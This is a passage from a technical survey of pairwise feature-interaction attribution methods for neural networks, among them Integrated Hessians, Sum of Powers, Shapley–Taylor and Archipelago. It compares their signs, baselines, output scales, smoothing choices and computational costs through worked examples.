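With two features, IH and SP give the pair the same sign if the Taylor series meets a condition on its mixed terms, which are those containing both features, with exponents m1 and m2 of at least 1. The condition concerns the value of each mixed term at the input, including its coefficient.

1. SP gives the pair the full value of every mixed term.
2. IH gives the pair a fraction 2m1m2/(m1 + m2)² of each mixed term.
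3. That fraction is always positive. It is never more than 1/2, because (m1 − m2)² ≥ 0 rearranges to 4m1m2 ≤ (m1 + m2)².
4. If all the non-zero mixed terms have the same sign at the input, nothing cancels in either sum. IH's pair term then has the same sign as SP's and at most half its size.

IH gives exactly half when every mixed term has equal exponents, as in exclusive-or. As x1¹⁰⁰x2 showed, there is no lower limit above zero.

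The condition can hold at one input and fail at another. For x1x2 + x1²x2 at (1, 1), both monomials are positive, and the pair term is 2 for SP and 0.94 for IH. At (−1, 1), the monomials are −1 and +1, and the pair term is zero for SP and −0.06 for IH, so neither the bound of one half nor the agreement in sign holds.

The argument also requires the Taylor series to converge at the input, which it may not do for a trained network. Whether or not it converges, the two pair terms can't have opposite signs if the mixed partial never changes sign in the rectangle. This is because both terms are Δ1Δ2 times a weighted average or sum of the mixed partial, with nonnegative weights, taken over the rectangle for SP and along its diagonal for IH. The mixed partial of a single softplus unit applied to w1x1 + w2x2 + b never changes sign, because it has the sign of w1w2 everywhere. In a network that adds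 many such units, it can change sign, since w1w2 may be positive in some units and negative in others.

This second condition protects the sign but not the bound. Take

F = x1x2 + x1²x2²/2 − (x1³x2 + x1x2³)/3

The function's mixed partial is 1 − (x1 − x2)², which is never negative between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and is largest on the diagonal, where IH samples it. SP gives the pair 5/6 and IH gives it 1/2, or 60% of SP's value.

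With more than two features, IH, augmented IH, SP and Shapley–Taylor still can't give a pair {i, j} opposite signs if every Taylor term that contains both i and j has the same sign at the input, because none of their shares is negative. But the bound of one half no longer applies. For a monomial in three features, IH's share for a pair is always smaller than SP's but can be more than half of it. In x1x2x3, for example, the shares are 2/9 and 1/3. With four features, IH's share can be larger than SP's. In x1³x2³x3x4, IH gives the pair {1, 2} 0.28 and SP gives it 0.25.

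Methods that use only on and off values need only the second differences. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues write the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index, Shapley–Taylor and second-order Faith-Shap as weighted sums of second differences over all the contexts formed by the other features, with weights that total 1. The weights are also positive for these three indices, so if the second difference has the same sign in every context, all three scores have that sign.

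With 20 features, a pair has 262,144 contexts, so checking them all is rarely practical. Finding two contexts with opposite signs takes far less work and is enough to show that the condition fails. In x1x2 − 2.5x1x2x3, the pair x1 and x2 has only two contexts, and they have opposite signs.

### What "positive interaction" may mean

The scores for the pair {1, 2} in the third function are all correct answers, but to different questions:

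| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Synergy, +1 | How much more features 1 and 2 add together than separately while feature 3 is absent |
| Mixed partial at the input, −1.5 | How the slope in feature 1 changes with feature 2 at the input |
| Shapley interaction index, −0.25 | How much feature 1's Shapley value changes if feature 2 is always present instead of always absent |
| Shapley–Taylor and SP, +0.17 | The pair's share of the output when pairs must absorb the three-way interaction |
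| IH, −0.06 | The pair's share of the output when IG divides its own attributions |
| Faith-Shap, −0.25 | The pair's coefficient in the best prediction of the on/off outputs from single features and pairs |

This function has no exponent above 1, so the mixed partial at the input equals the second difference with feature 3 on. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses that second difference to measure pairwise interaction, with all other features held at their input values. It describes the sign of an interaction as local and relative to the reference distribution used to replace removed features. In the third function, moving feature 3 alone to its baseline changes the interaction from −1.5 to +1.

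An interaction can also be positive when two features' effects overlap rather than reinforce each other. In F = −x1 − x2 + x1x2, each feature alone lowers the output by 1, and both together also lower it by 1. SP gives the pair +1 and IH gives it +1/2. The positive term corrects for the overlap, because adding the second feature doesn't lower the output any further. Interpreting the sign therefore also requires knowing the signs of the two single-feature effects.

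In functional ANOVA, the sign of a pair term can change between inputs even when the relationship between the features is fixed. For exclusive-or, the coefficient of the product term is −2 at every input. With uniform binary data, however, the pair term is −1/2 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and +1/2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the output is above average.

### Which decomposition to prefer

The case for IH is that each row of its interaction matrix sums to that feature's IG attribution, as Butler and colleagues note. A user who already reports IG values can therefore break them down further without changing them. Janizek and colleagues add that without completeness, the scale of an interaction score has no clear interpretation.

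Both properties hold for x1x2 − 2x1⁹x2, yet IH gives the model's only interaction the wrong sign. The rows sum correctly to −1.3 and 0.3, but these sums don't determine the signs of the individual entries. IH is therefore a poor choice for deciding whether a pair raised or lowered an output, unless one of the conditions for agreement holds.

SP and Shapley–Taylor both satisfy completeness and assign each two-feature interaction to its own pair. But they also assign all larger interactions to the largest groups they report, which here are pairs. *Faith-Shap* argues that this favors the maximum order too heavily and makes the scores at every order less faithful to the model.

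The third function supports part of that objection. With features 1 and 2 on and feature 3 off, the true output is 1. The Shapley–Taylor scores add up to a prediction of 0.17, and the Faith-Shap scores to 0.58. But Faith-Shap also gives each single feature a score of +0.42, although none of them changes the output when switched on alone. Faith-Shap is therefore better for approximating the model with a simple formula but worse for finding out what a feature does by itself.

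Dhamdhere and colleagues are right that the Shapley interaction index amplifies interactions. In the third function, its scores total −4.25 for an output change of −1.5. Its negative sign is easier to defend, because the score of −0.25 is the plain average of +1 and −1.5, and a user who has no reason to favor one context over the other may well want that average. Shapley–Taylor's score is positive because it gives twice as much weight to the context where feature 3 is absent.

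Functional ANOVA suits questions about a population of inputs, such as which feature pairs account for the variation in a model's predictions. It is less suited to explaining why one output differs from a reference case, because its terms describe departures from the average.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it improbable that one method is best, and they recommend choosing according to the application. They point to the economics of cost sharing, where researchers have long compared rules with different strengths, including the Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule that IG adapts to machine learning. Fumagalli and colleagues likewise say that the right way to extend the Shapley value to interactions is an open question.

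This view is persuasive for interactions among three or more features, where a list of pair scores has to leave something out, but less so for two. With two features, the synergy is by definition the right quantity for measuring how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. SP, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all report the synergy in this case, whereas IH measures something else.

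For a pair of features in a larger model, a user can compute the second difference twice, once with all the other features off and once with all of them on, using eight model outputs in total. If the two results have opposite signs, as they do in the third function, no single score for the pair can show that the interaction changes sign, so the user also needs to report which features cause the change.

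## Choices that change the result on a real network

Before computing any of these scores, a user has to choose a baseline and an output scale. If the method uses second derivatives of a ReLU network, the user also has to choose a way to smooth the network. Each choice can change a pair's score even when the model and the method stay the same, and the baseline and the output scale can also reverse the score's sign.

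### The baseline

For F = x1x2, the mixed partial is 1 everywhere, so the pair's synergy is Δ1Δ2 for any baseline, where Δ1 and Δ2 are the changes in each feature from baseline to input. At the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives 1 × 1 = 1, while (2, 0) gives −1 × 1 = −1 because feature 1 falls from 2 to 1.

| Baseline | Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | SP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
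| (0, 0) | IH | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | SP | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | IH | −0.25 | 1.75 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Average of both | SP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of both | IH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both signs are correct. From (0, 0), the output rises only if both features rise. From (2, 0), raising feature 2 alone would add 2, but the fall in feature 1 reduces that gain by 1.

A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline has Δi = 0, so all its pair terms are zero. If the baseline is a black image, for example, black pixels get no interaction attribution, even if the model recognizes an object by its dark parts.

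Expected Hessians is Janizek and colleagues' name for the version of IH that averages over baselines. Each step draws a baseline from the training data and random values of α and β, then evaluates the Hessian at the resulting point. The score is the average over many steps. Two hundred steps can therefore cover 200 baselines with the same amount of computation as 200 points on the line from one baseline to the input, although the result is noisier.

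Averaging over baselines can hide an interaction. In the last two rows of the table, the pair terms of +1 and −1 cancel, which leaves the same result as for the function F = x2. More generally, the average synergy of x1x2 over many baselines is (x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2) plus the covariance of the two features, where μ1 and μ2 are the baselines' means. For an input at the mean, only the covariance remains, which is a property of the data rather than of the model.

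Averaging absolute values, as Cui and colleagues do with Hessians over a data set, would prevent the cancellation, but the scores would no longer sum to the change in output. Reporting the signed average of the pair term alongside its range across baselines preserves that sum and shows whether positive and negative values cancelled.

Janizek and colleagues compared four choices of baseline on simulated data, where the target was a sum of products of independent, normally distributed features with mean zero. Two choices used a single baseline, either the minimum of every feature or one random point within the features' ranges. The other two averaged over many baselines, either random points from those ranges or the training data. For each choice, they ranked interactions by IH score and measured how quickly the error grew as they destroyed the top-ranked ones. Both averages did better than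 either single baseline, and averaging over the training data did best.

The formula for the average synergy explains this ranking. When features are independent with means of zero, averaging over the training data gives each product its own value, xixj. A minimum baseline of (−3, −3) instead gives a synergy of 9 when both features are 0, even though their product is 0. The comparison did not include a single baseline at zero, which would give the same pair terms as the training average for these products. The experiment is therefore good evidence against badly placed baselines, but weak evidence that averaging is better than one well-chosen baseline.

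### The scale of the output

A classifier usually computes a score z and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A user can explain either the score or the probability, and the choice affects whether features interact.

Suppose the log-odds are z = x1 + x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The model is additive on the log-odds scale, but not on the probability scale, where the output is 0.50 with both features off, 0.88 with one on and 0.98 with both on. The pair's synergy on the probability scale is therefore 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

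| Output explained | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Pair synergy | Total | IH pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.28 | 0.48 | −0.14 |

The interaction occurs because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once one feature has raised the probability to 0.88, the other can add at most 0.12.

Changing the model's intercept can reverse the sign of the interaction. If z = x1 + x2 − 4, the probability is 0.02 with both features off, 0.12 with one on and 0.50 with both on, which gives a synergy of +0.28. The features still add in z, but the probabilities now fall on the lower half of the sigmoid curve, where the slope is increasing.

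The chain rule separates the two sources of interaction. Writing g for the function that converts z to p,

∂²p/∂x1∂x2 = g′(z) × ∂²z/∂x1∂x2 + g″(z) × (∂z/∂x1)(∂z/∂x2)

The first term is the interaction in the log-odds, rescaled. The second comes from the curvature of the sigmoid and is present even when the log-odds are additive. Because g″ is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above 0.5, two features that both raise the score seem to reinforce each other when p is low and overlap when p is high.

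The log-odds scale is therefore better for testing whether the network combines two features other than by adding their evidence. The probability scale is better for questions about the prediction itself, such as how much of a patient's increase in predicted risk depends on two conditions occurring together. A doctor who acts when the risk passes 20% needs the probability scale, because that threshold is a probability.

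Sarpong and Commey define the output of a multi-class model as the score before the softmax, the function that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the softmax output as their example. A single class's score can include an interaction that has no effect on the probabilities. For example, adding x1x2 to the score of every class leaves every probability unchanged. Using the difference between two classes' scores avoids this problem, because anything added to both cancels.

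Flattening can also occur inside the network. Janizek and colleagues found that in a sentiment classifier, negative adjectives describing the same film interact positively, because each one adds less when others are present. The model was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and 99.84% confident after they added three more negative adjectives. The log-odds rose only from 6.26 to 6.44, so explaining the log-odds instead of the probability would probably not remove this interaction.

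### Smoothing a ReLU network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they are undefined. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, before applying IH. (They print e^(−βz), which would approximate ReLU(−z).) The network needs no retraining. They cite a 2019 proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that the replacement changes a model's outputs and first-order attributions very little.

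β controls how sharply softplus bends. Softplus is furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is ln(2)/β. Its second derivative is a bump around zero with height β/4 and area 1. Raising β makes the bump taller and narrower without changing its area, so as β goes to infinity, the contribution of each kink that the line crosses approaches a fixed amount.

For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the line crosses the kink halfway, at u = 1/2. IH's weight there is (1/2) × ln 2, or about 0.35. The sum x1 + x2 increases by 2 along the line, so the bump's area, measured in u, is 1/2. The factor of 2 in the pair term cancels this, so the pair term is about 0.35. IG gives each feature 1/2. Subtracting half of the pair term from each leaves main effects of about 0.33.

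| Function | IH, each feature | IH, pair | SP, each feature | SP, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ReLU (sharp limit for IH) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |

SP needs no smoothing, so its values in the last row describe the original network.

In every row the output changes by exactly 1 and IG gives each feature exactly 1/2, but IH's pair term at β = 10 is almost three times its value at β = 1. So even if smoothing preserves the change in output and the first-order attributions, it may not preserve the interactions. A better way to check the interactions is to double β and see whether the pair terms change.

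Smoothing can also break implementation invariance, one of the axioms used to justify IH. The networks ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(10(x1 + x2 − 1))/10 compute the same function. But if we replace ReLU with softplus at β = 1 in both, the second network equals the first smoothed at β = 10, so its pair term is 0.34 instead of 0.12. The two terms agree only in the limit as β goes to infinity, because the same β can smooth networks with different weights by different amounts.

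Even the sharp limit can miss an interaction. For ReLU(x1 − x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the output is 1 with both features on, 2 with only feature 1 on, and 0 with only feature 2 on, so the pair's synergy is 1 − 2 − 0 = −1. But the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) touches the kink only at the baseline, where IH's weight is zero, so IH's pair term tends to zero as β grows. The same happens for every pair in any ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added before each ReLU) if the baseline is zero, because multiplying the input by a positive number never switches a unit on or off. Most networks have biases, but IH still counts only the kinks that its one line crosses.

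A high β also makes the integral harder to compute. Janizek and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network, softplus(w1x1 + … + wdxd), a number of interpolation points on the order of dβ²/ε is enough to keep the error below ε, where d is the number of input features. The argument has three steps:

1. If a function only rises or only falls along the line, its integral lies between the sum that uses the start of every step and the sum that uses the end. The error is at most the difference between these sums.
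2. With k steps in each of the two integrals, the difference is about 2/k times the change in the mixed partial between the baseline and the input. (The printed proof has (2k − 1)/k where the double sum gives (2k − 1)/k². The printed version would not shrink as k grows.)
3. That change is limited by the third derivative of softplus, which is never larger than β²/(6√3), and by the changes in the d features. The error is therefore at most proportional to dβ²/k.

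The same argument for IG uses the second derivative, which peaks at β/4, and gives dβ/ε. Doubling β doubles the bound for IG but quadruples it for IH. The bound omits the size of the weights and the distance from the baseline, and applies to only one entry of the table. Bounding the error in the sum of all entries adds another factor of d².

The network in the theorem is a single softplus unit, so Janizek and colleagues also tested networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers of 50 units each, using random weights and 100 input features. They tried β values of 1, 5, 10 and 20. With smaller values, the sum of the IH table approached the change in output with fewer points, particularly in the deeper network. However, this is the change in output of the smoothed network, which differs more from the original network when β is smaller.

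There are other ways to smooth the network. *H-Sets* replaces ReLU with a different smooth function, chosen to stay closer to ReLU while keeping the Hessian stable. *SmoothHess* (2023) leaves the activations unchanged and smooths the network's output by averaging it over Gaussian noise added to the input. Averaging the Hessians of a ReLU network would give only zeros, so the method estimates the Hessian of the averaged output from gradients, using an extension of Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions.

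This approach smooths the function itself, so it gives the same answer for two networks that compute the same function. The user sets the size of the neighborhood through the amount of noise, which also affects the result. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), the mixed partial of the smoothed function is 0.21 when the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, and practically zero when it is 0.1. The result describes the interaction around one point, so it is not a share of the output.

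### Computing the Integrated Hessian

The calculation relies on a shortcut for second derivatives. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, gives the slopes in all d features at once. The dot product of this gradient with a fixed vector v is a single number, and differentiating that number gives the Hessian times v. This takes only a few times as much computation as the gradient and doesn't require the whole Hessian. *Pair the Dots* (2020), which applies the technique to a model's weights instead of its inputs, credits it to Pearlmutter in 1994.

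To compute an IH table:

1. Choose the output, the input and the baseline, and replace any ReLUs with softplus.
2. Choose K points on the line from baseline to input.
3. At each point, compute one Hessian–vector product for each feature j, with v equal to 1 for that feature and 0 elsewhere. Each product gives one column of the Hessian.
4. Multiply each entry by ΔiΔj and by the weight u(−ln u), and average over the points.
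5. Add the first-order part to the diagonal entries.
6. Add up all the entries and compare the total with F(x) − F(x'). If the gap is too large, use more points.

The full table has d² entries and needs Kd products. The interactions of a single feature fill one column, which needs K products. For text, if v contains Δ for one word's coordinates and zeros elsewhere, one product per point gives that word's interactions with every other word, however long the embeddings are.

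Janizek and colleagues report that about 50 points were often enough for approximate completeness. Larger models and inputs needed more, but fewer than 300 were sufficient on any problem. The team used 256 for the sentiment classifier.

Where the points fall within each step also affects the result. In Janizek and colleagues' discrete sum, α and β take the values 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, the upper ends of the steps. For x1x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each ordered entry should be 0.25. A 7 × 7 grid of these points gives 0.327, and a 17 × 17 grid (289 points) gives 0.280. Midpoints give exactly 0.25 on either grid. The single weighted sum over u gives 0.252 with ten midpoints.

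The completeness check in step 6 detects this kind of error, since the total for the 7 × 7 grid is 1.31 instead of 1. It can miss errors that cancel, so it helps to compare each row with its IG value too. Calculating each diagonal entry by subtracting the rest of its row from the IG value would be simpler, but the rows would then sum correctly even if every interaction were wrong.

### How the running times compare

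Janizek and colleagues timed IH and several other methods on softplus networks with five layers of 128 units each and 5, 50 or 500 input features. Each method had to compute every pairwise interaction for 1,000 inputs. The Shapley interaction index is impractical to compute exactly, so they approximated it with 200 random samples. With 500 features, the computation did not finish, and they estimated it would take 1,000 hours, or about an hour per input. If every pair needs 200 samples of four outputs each, that is about 100 billion model evaluations.

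With 500 features, IH was also faster than several methods that don't use Shapley values. Their 2020 preprint says that it was slower than existing methods when there were few features. Counting the operations suggests why:

| Features | Pairs | Outputs needed for all pair synergies | Hessian–vector products for IH, with K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 250 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,276 | 2,500 |
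| 500 | 124,750 | 125,251 | 25,000 |

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, while the number of Hessian-vector products grows linearly. Each product takes more compute than a model evaluation, so the compute saved at 500 features is less than the difference in counts implies.

The measured times also depend on the software. Janizek and colleagues note that deep learning libraries already compute Hessians in parallel, and argue that running separate evaluations for each pair in parallel takes more work. But those evaluations are independent, so a program can process many in one batch. The test is convincing about how long it takes to sample the Shapley interaction index for every pair, but less convincing about how the faster methods rank.

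Storage limits all the methods that produce a full table. *SmoothHess* estimates that the table for a typical ImageNet photograph would have about 10 billion entries, which would need 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. It suggests computing only the leading eigenvectors, the combinations of features along which the output curves most.

### The cost of Sum of Powers

The expensive part of SP is sharing out larger interactions, because the score for each pair {i, j} combines two Shapley values of IG attributions. For d features, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define the one for the effect of j on feature i's attribution as

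Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 2)!/(d − 1)!] × [IGi with S, i and j on − IGi with S and i on]

The sum runs over every set S of the other d − 2 features, so the calculation requires feature i's attribution for every combination of features that includes i. The second Shapley value requires feature j's attribution for every combination that includes j. Computing both values for one pair takes 3 × 2^(d−2) different inputs.

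One run of IG gives attributions for every feature that is on, so different pairs can share runs. The whole table requires one run for each of the 2^d − 1 non-empty combinations of features, only a third more runs than a single pair needs. Each run takes K gradients.

With 20 features and K = 50, the costs compare as follows:

| Scores | Calculations |
|---|---|
| All single and pair synergies | 211 outputs |
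| IH | 1,000 Hessian–vector products |
| Augmented IH | 211 outputs and 10,500 Hessian–vector products |
| Shapley–Taylor, exact | 1,048,576 outputs |
| SP, exact | About 52 million gradients |

Augmented IH takes more computation than IH because it needs a separate line for each pair of features, on which only those two change. But its computation grows with the square of the number of features, while exact SP takes twice as much computation with each additional feature. For a large network, augmented IH is therefore the more practical of the two methods that use derivatives and pass the baseline test.

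Sampling makes SP feasible for more features. The sampling that Baniecki and colleagues recommend for Meta-IG also works for SP. A single sample can cover both the Shapley value and the integral inside IG:

1. Choose a size from 0 to d − 2, with equal probability, and a random set S of that size from the other features.
2. Choose a random fraction α between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient a fraction α of the way from the baseline to each of three inputs: one with S, i and j on, one with S and i on, and one with S and j on.
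4. Take the slope in feature i at the first point minus the slope at the second, and multiply by Δi. Take the slope in feature j at the first point minus the slope at the third, and multiply by Δj. Add the two results.

The average of many samples approaches the exact score for the pair, and each sample takes three gradients regardless of the number of features. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. This is practical for a few chosen pairs, but taking 200 samples for each of the 124,750 pairs of 500 features would require about 75 million gradients per input.

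## Finding interactions with second differences and crediting them by another rule

Suppose a film review contains the words "bad" and "awful". Either word alone lowers a sentiment model's output by 1, but together they lower it by only 1.5. If each feature equals 1 when its word is present, the model is F = −x1 − x2 + 0.5x1x2. SP gives this pair +0.5 and IH gives it +0.25, so both methods give a positive score to two words that make the prediction more negative.

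In *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) object that IH and Shapley–Taylor use a single number for two different quantities, how strongly features interact and how much the group contributes to the output. Their example is a sentence from Janizek and colleagues, "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The model classifies it as negative, yet both methods give positive scores to pairs such as "bad" and "awful". A user who sees those scores might conclude that a working model is broken.

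Tsang and colleagues' method, Archipelago, uses one formula to detect interactions and another to credit them. In their 2021 survey, they divide the field the same way, into methods that find interacting groups and methods that explain what a given group does.

### Detecting pairs in two contexts

The detection step, ArchDetect, replaces the mixed partial derivative with a second difference. For features i and j, with all other features held fixed, the strength of the interaction is

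ωij = ([F(both on) − F(only i on) − F(only j on) + F(neither on)] / (hihj))²

where hi and hj are the sizes of the changes Δi and Δj. For small changes, the fraction approximates the mixed partial. In their text and image experiments, Tsang and colleagues set hi and hj to 1, so the score is simply the squared second difference. The formula needs no derivatives and works on ReLU networks without smoothing.

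A pair's second difference depends on which other features are on, and there are usually too many of these contexts to check them all. ArchDetect computes ωij in two contexts, with all the other features on and with all of them off, and averages the two values. With 20 features, scoring all 190 pairs takes 422 model outputs.

For x1x2 − 2.5x1x2x3, the second difference for features 1 and 2 is +1 with feature 3 off and −1.5 with it on. ArchDetect averages the squares, 1 and 2.25, to give the pair a score of 1.625. Squaring stops the two contexts from cancelling, so ArchDetect detects this interaction better than any signed average would, but its score doesn't show that the interaction changes sign.

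To justify using only these contexts, Tsang and colleagues assume that no interaction among more than three features depends on a mixture of input and baseline values. They argue that a blank token is meaningless and so shouldn't interact with real words.

A model that saturates can break this assumption. Take F = min(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, 2), with a zero baseline and every feature equal to 1 at the input. Any two features are enough to reach the maximum. For every pair, the second difference is 0 when the other two features are both off or both on. It is −1 when exactly one of them is on, but ArchDetect never checks that case, so it finds no interactions in this function. A review with four strongly negative words could produce similar behavior, although a real network's output would flatten more gradually.

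To test the choice of contexts, Tsang and colleagues added random contexts to the average and measured how much the list of top pairs changed. Adding the all-off context to the all-on one changed the list a lot, while adding a third context changed it much less. This supports using the first two, but a third context makes up only a third of the average, so it would usually change the list less anyway.

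They also tested detection on four functions of 40 features with known interactions, and scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a sum of products, ArchDetect, IH, Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index all scored 1.0. The other three functions contain logical "and" conditions, which are true only when certain features all have particular values. ArchDetect scored 1.0 on each of these, while Shapley–Taylor scored between 0.55 and 0.78 and the Shapley interaction index scored about 0.5. They reported no IH results for these three functions.

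The "and" functions were chosen to suit ArchDetect's two contexts, so its perfect scores are unsurprising. The Shapley methods' low scores are also weak evidence about their definitions. In one of these functions, each condition requires 20 features to have their input values. Exact Shapley interaction scores for this function would be positive for every interacting pair and zero for every other pair, giving an AUC of 1.0. But computing exact scores for 40 features takes about a trillion model outputs, so the low scores must come from approximation.

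### Merging pairs and crediting groups

After detection, Archipelago merges any pairs that share a feature. If it detects {1, 2} and {2, 5}, it forms the group {1, 2, 5}. Features in no detected pair each form their own group, so every feature ends up in exactly one group.

The crediting step, ArchAttribute, switches on one group and records the change from the baseline:

score of group I = F(only I on) − F(x')

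This is the sum of all the synergies inside the group, including those of its single features. For "bad" and "awful", the group scores −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which is negative, as a reader expects.

The scores are complete if the groups capture every interaction. The proof by Tsang and colleagues has three steps:

1. If no interaction crosses from one group to another, the output for any on/off combination is a constant plus a sum of functions, one for each group.
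2. Switching on one group changes only that group's function, so the group's score is the change in its function.
3. Adding the changes for all groups gives F(x) − F(x').

If detection misses an interaction, the second step fails. In the saturating function above, each feature scores 1 on its own, so the scores add up to 4, but the output rises by only 2.

Completeness can also fail by design. Showing every detected interaction might merge the whole input into one group, so Tsang and colleagues keep only the top three pairs for text and the top five for images before merging. They suggest a slider that lets users vary this number, and illustrate it with a review that calls a film predictable but praises its style. At the lowest setting, "predictable" and "but" have negative scores. At higher settings, with enough pairs included, both words join "jumps" and "style" in a group with a positive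 score.

### A strong interaction with zero credit

For F(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 at (1, 1), the second difference is −2, so ArchDetect gives the pair a strength of 4 and puts the features in one group. ArchAttribute then gives the group F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 0. IH gives the pair −1, and SP gives it −2.

The zero is correct for the group as a whole, because switching on both features does not change the output. A user can read the effect of a phrase or an image region on the prediction directly from the score. The score also avoids dividing the interaction between the pair and its members, which IH and SP do differently.

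However, Archipelago's two numbers don't show the sign of the interaction. The opposite model, −x1 − x2 + 2x1x2, also has a strength of 4 and a group score of 0, although each feature alone now lowers the output and the interaction raises it.

### The comparison with the Integrated Hessian

Tsang and colleagues compared crediting methods on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated individual phrases on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The researchers measured how well the top and bottom 10% of each method's phrase scores correlated with these ratings.

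The image experiments used ResNet152, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and pictures divided into labelled segments. The AUC measured how well a method's scores separated segments of the predicted class from the others.

| Method | Phrase correlation | Segment AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| IG | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Output change when the group is removed from the input | 0.639 | 0.705 |
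| Shapley–Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| IH | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

IH's correlation of 0.128 is strong evidence that a pair term is a poor measure of a phrase's sentiment, but not that IH measures interactions badly. The human ratings describe whole phrases, while a pair term by design excludes the effect each word has alone. For example, two negative words with overlapping effects should have a negative rating and a positive pair term.

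A fairer test would add the two words' main effects to their pair term before comparing the total with the rating. The IG result suggests how that test might turn out, because summing the IG values of the words in a phrase gives nearly the same total. The two totals differ only by half of each pair term between a word in the phrase and a word outside it.

The test also measures agreement with people rather than with the model. Tsang and colleagues explicitly want explanations to match users' prior beliefs. But if a model has learned to treat a negative phrase as positive, a faithful explanation should differ from the human rating.

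The gap between 0.836 and 0.639 also shows that the rated phrases often interacted with their context. Without such interactions, adding a group to the baseline and removing it from the input would give the same score. ArchAttribute leaves these interactions out. In "not very bad", for example, it scores "very bad" as though "not" were absent. That suits a comparison with ratings of isolated phrases, but it describes the phrase's role in the sentence less well.

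### How H-Sets finds groups of pixels

*H-Sets* also separates detection from crediting, but it returns to the Hessian for detection. It works on single pixels, whereas Archipelago needs larger image segments to keep the number of pairs manageable. The algorithm builds each group around a starting pixel:

1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network. Compute IG for every pixel, and start from the pixel with the highest value inside a region.
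2. Replace the ReLUs with a smooth function, and compute the starting pixel's row of the Hessian at the input. Add every pixel whose entry is above a threshold, set to 0.5.
3. If the group is still below its maximum size, move to the added pixel with the strongest interaction and repeat step 2. The maximum is 2,000 pixel features for ImageNet and 3,000 for CUB, a data set of bird photographs.
4. Start again in another region, until there are five groups.

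Computing one row at a time avoids storing the full Hessian. But the algorithm applies the threshold to the signed entry, not its absolute value, so it never links two pixels on the basis of a negative interaction. It would miss the interaction in x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, whose off-diagonal Hessian entries are −2.

### Why H-Sets keeps the Hessian out of the crediting step

*H-Sets* cites saturation as its reason for not assigning credit with the Hessian, since second derivatives vanish where the output is flat. This is a good argument against using the Hessian at the input to assign credit, but it doesn't apply in the same way to IH, which averages second derivatives along a path to avoid this problem. *H-Sets* objects to IH mainly because of the computation it requires. Saturation also affects detection, since a pixel whose Hessian entry is close to zero never joins a group.

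For crediting, *H-Sets* uses a gradient path method called IDG-Vis. For any subset T of a group, it takes the direction in which only the features in T move from the baseline towards the input, and measures the slope of the output in that direction:

IDG-Vis(T) = ∫₀¹ |∇F(x' + α(x − x')) · âT| dα

Here ∇F is the gradient, and âT is the vector with entry Δi for each feature i in T and zero elsewhere, scaled to length 1. The group's score is the sum of these values over randomly sampled subsets.

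*H-Sets* describes this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, the game-theory name for a synergy. But a synergy is an alternating sum that subtracts the effects of smaller groups, and IDG-Vis only adds. The difference is visible in functions of two features at (1, 1), with a zero baseline and each non-empty subset counted once:

| Function | Second difference | ArchDetect strength | ArchAttribute | IDG-Vis sum |
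|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.41 |
| x1x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.71 |
| −x1x2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.71 |
| x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 1.71 |

The additive function has the largest IDG-Vis score, although it has no interaction. The other three functions all score 1.71, although their outputs change by 1, −1 and 0. *H-Sets* claims that the group scores never add up to more than F(x) − F(x'), but this can't be true in general, because the scores are never negative and the output can fall. The scores are therefore not shares of the output, though they may still rank image regions usefully.

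### What the H-Sets experiments measured

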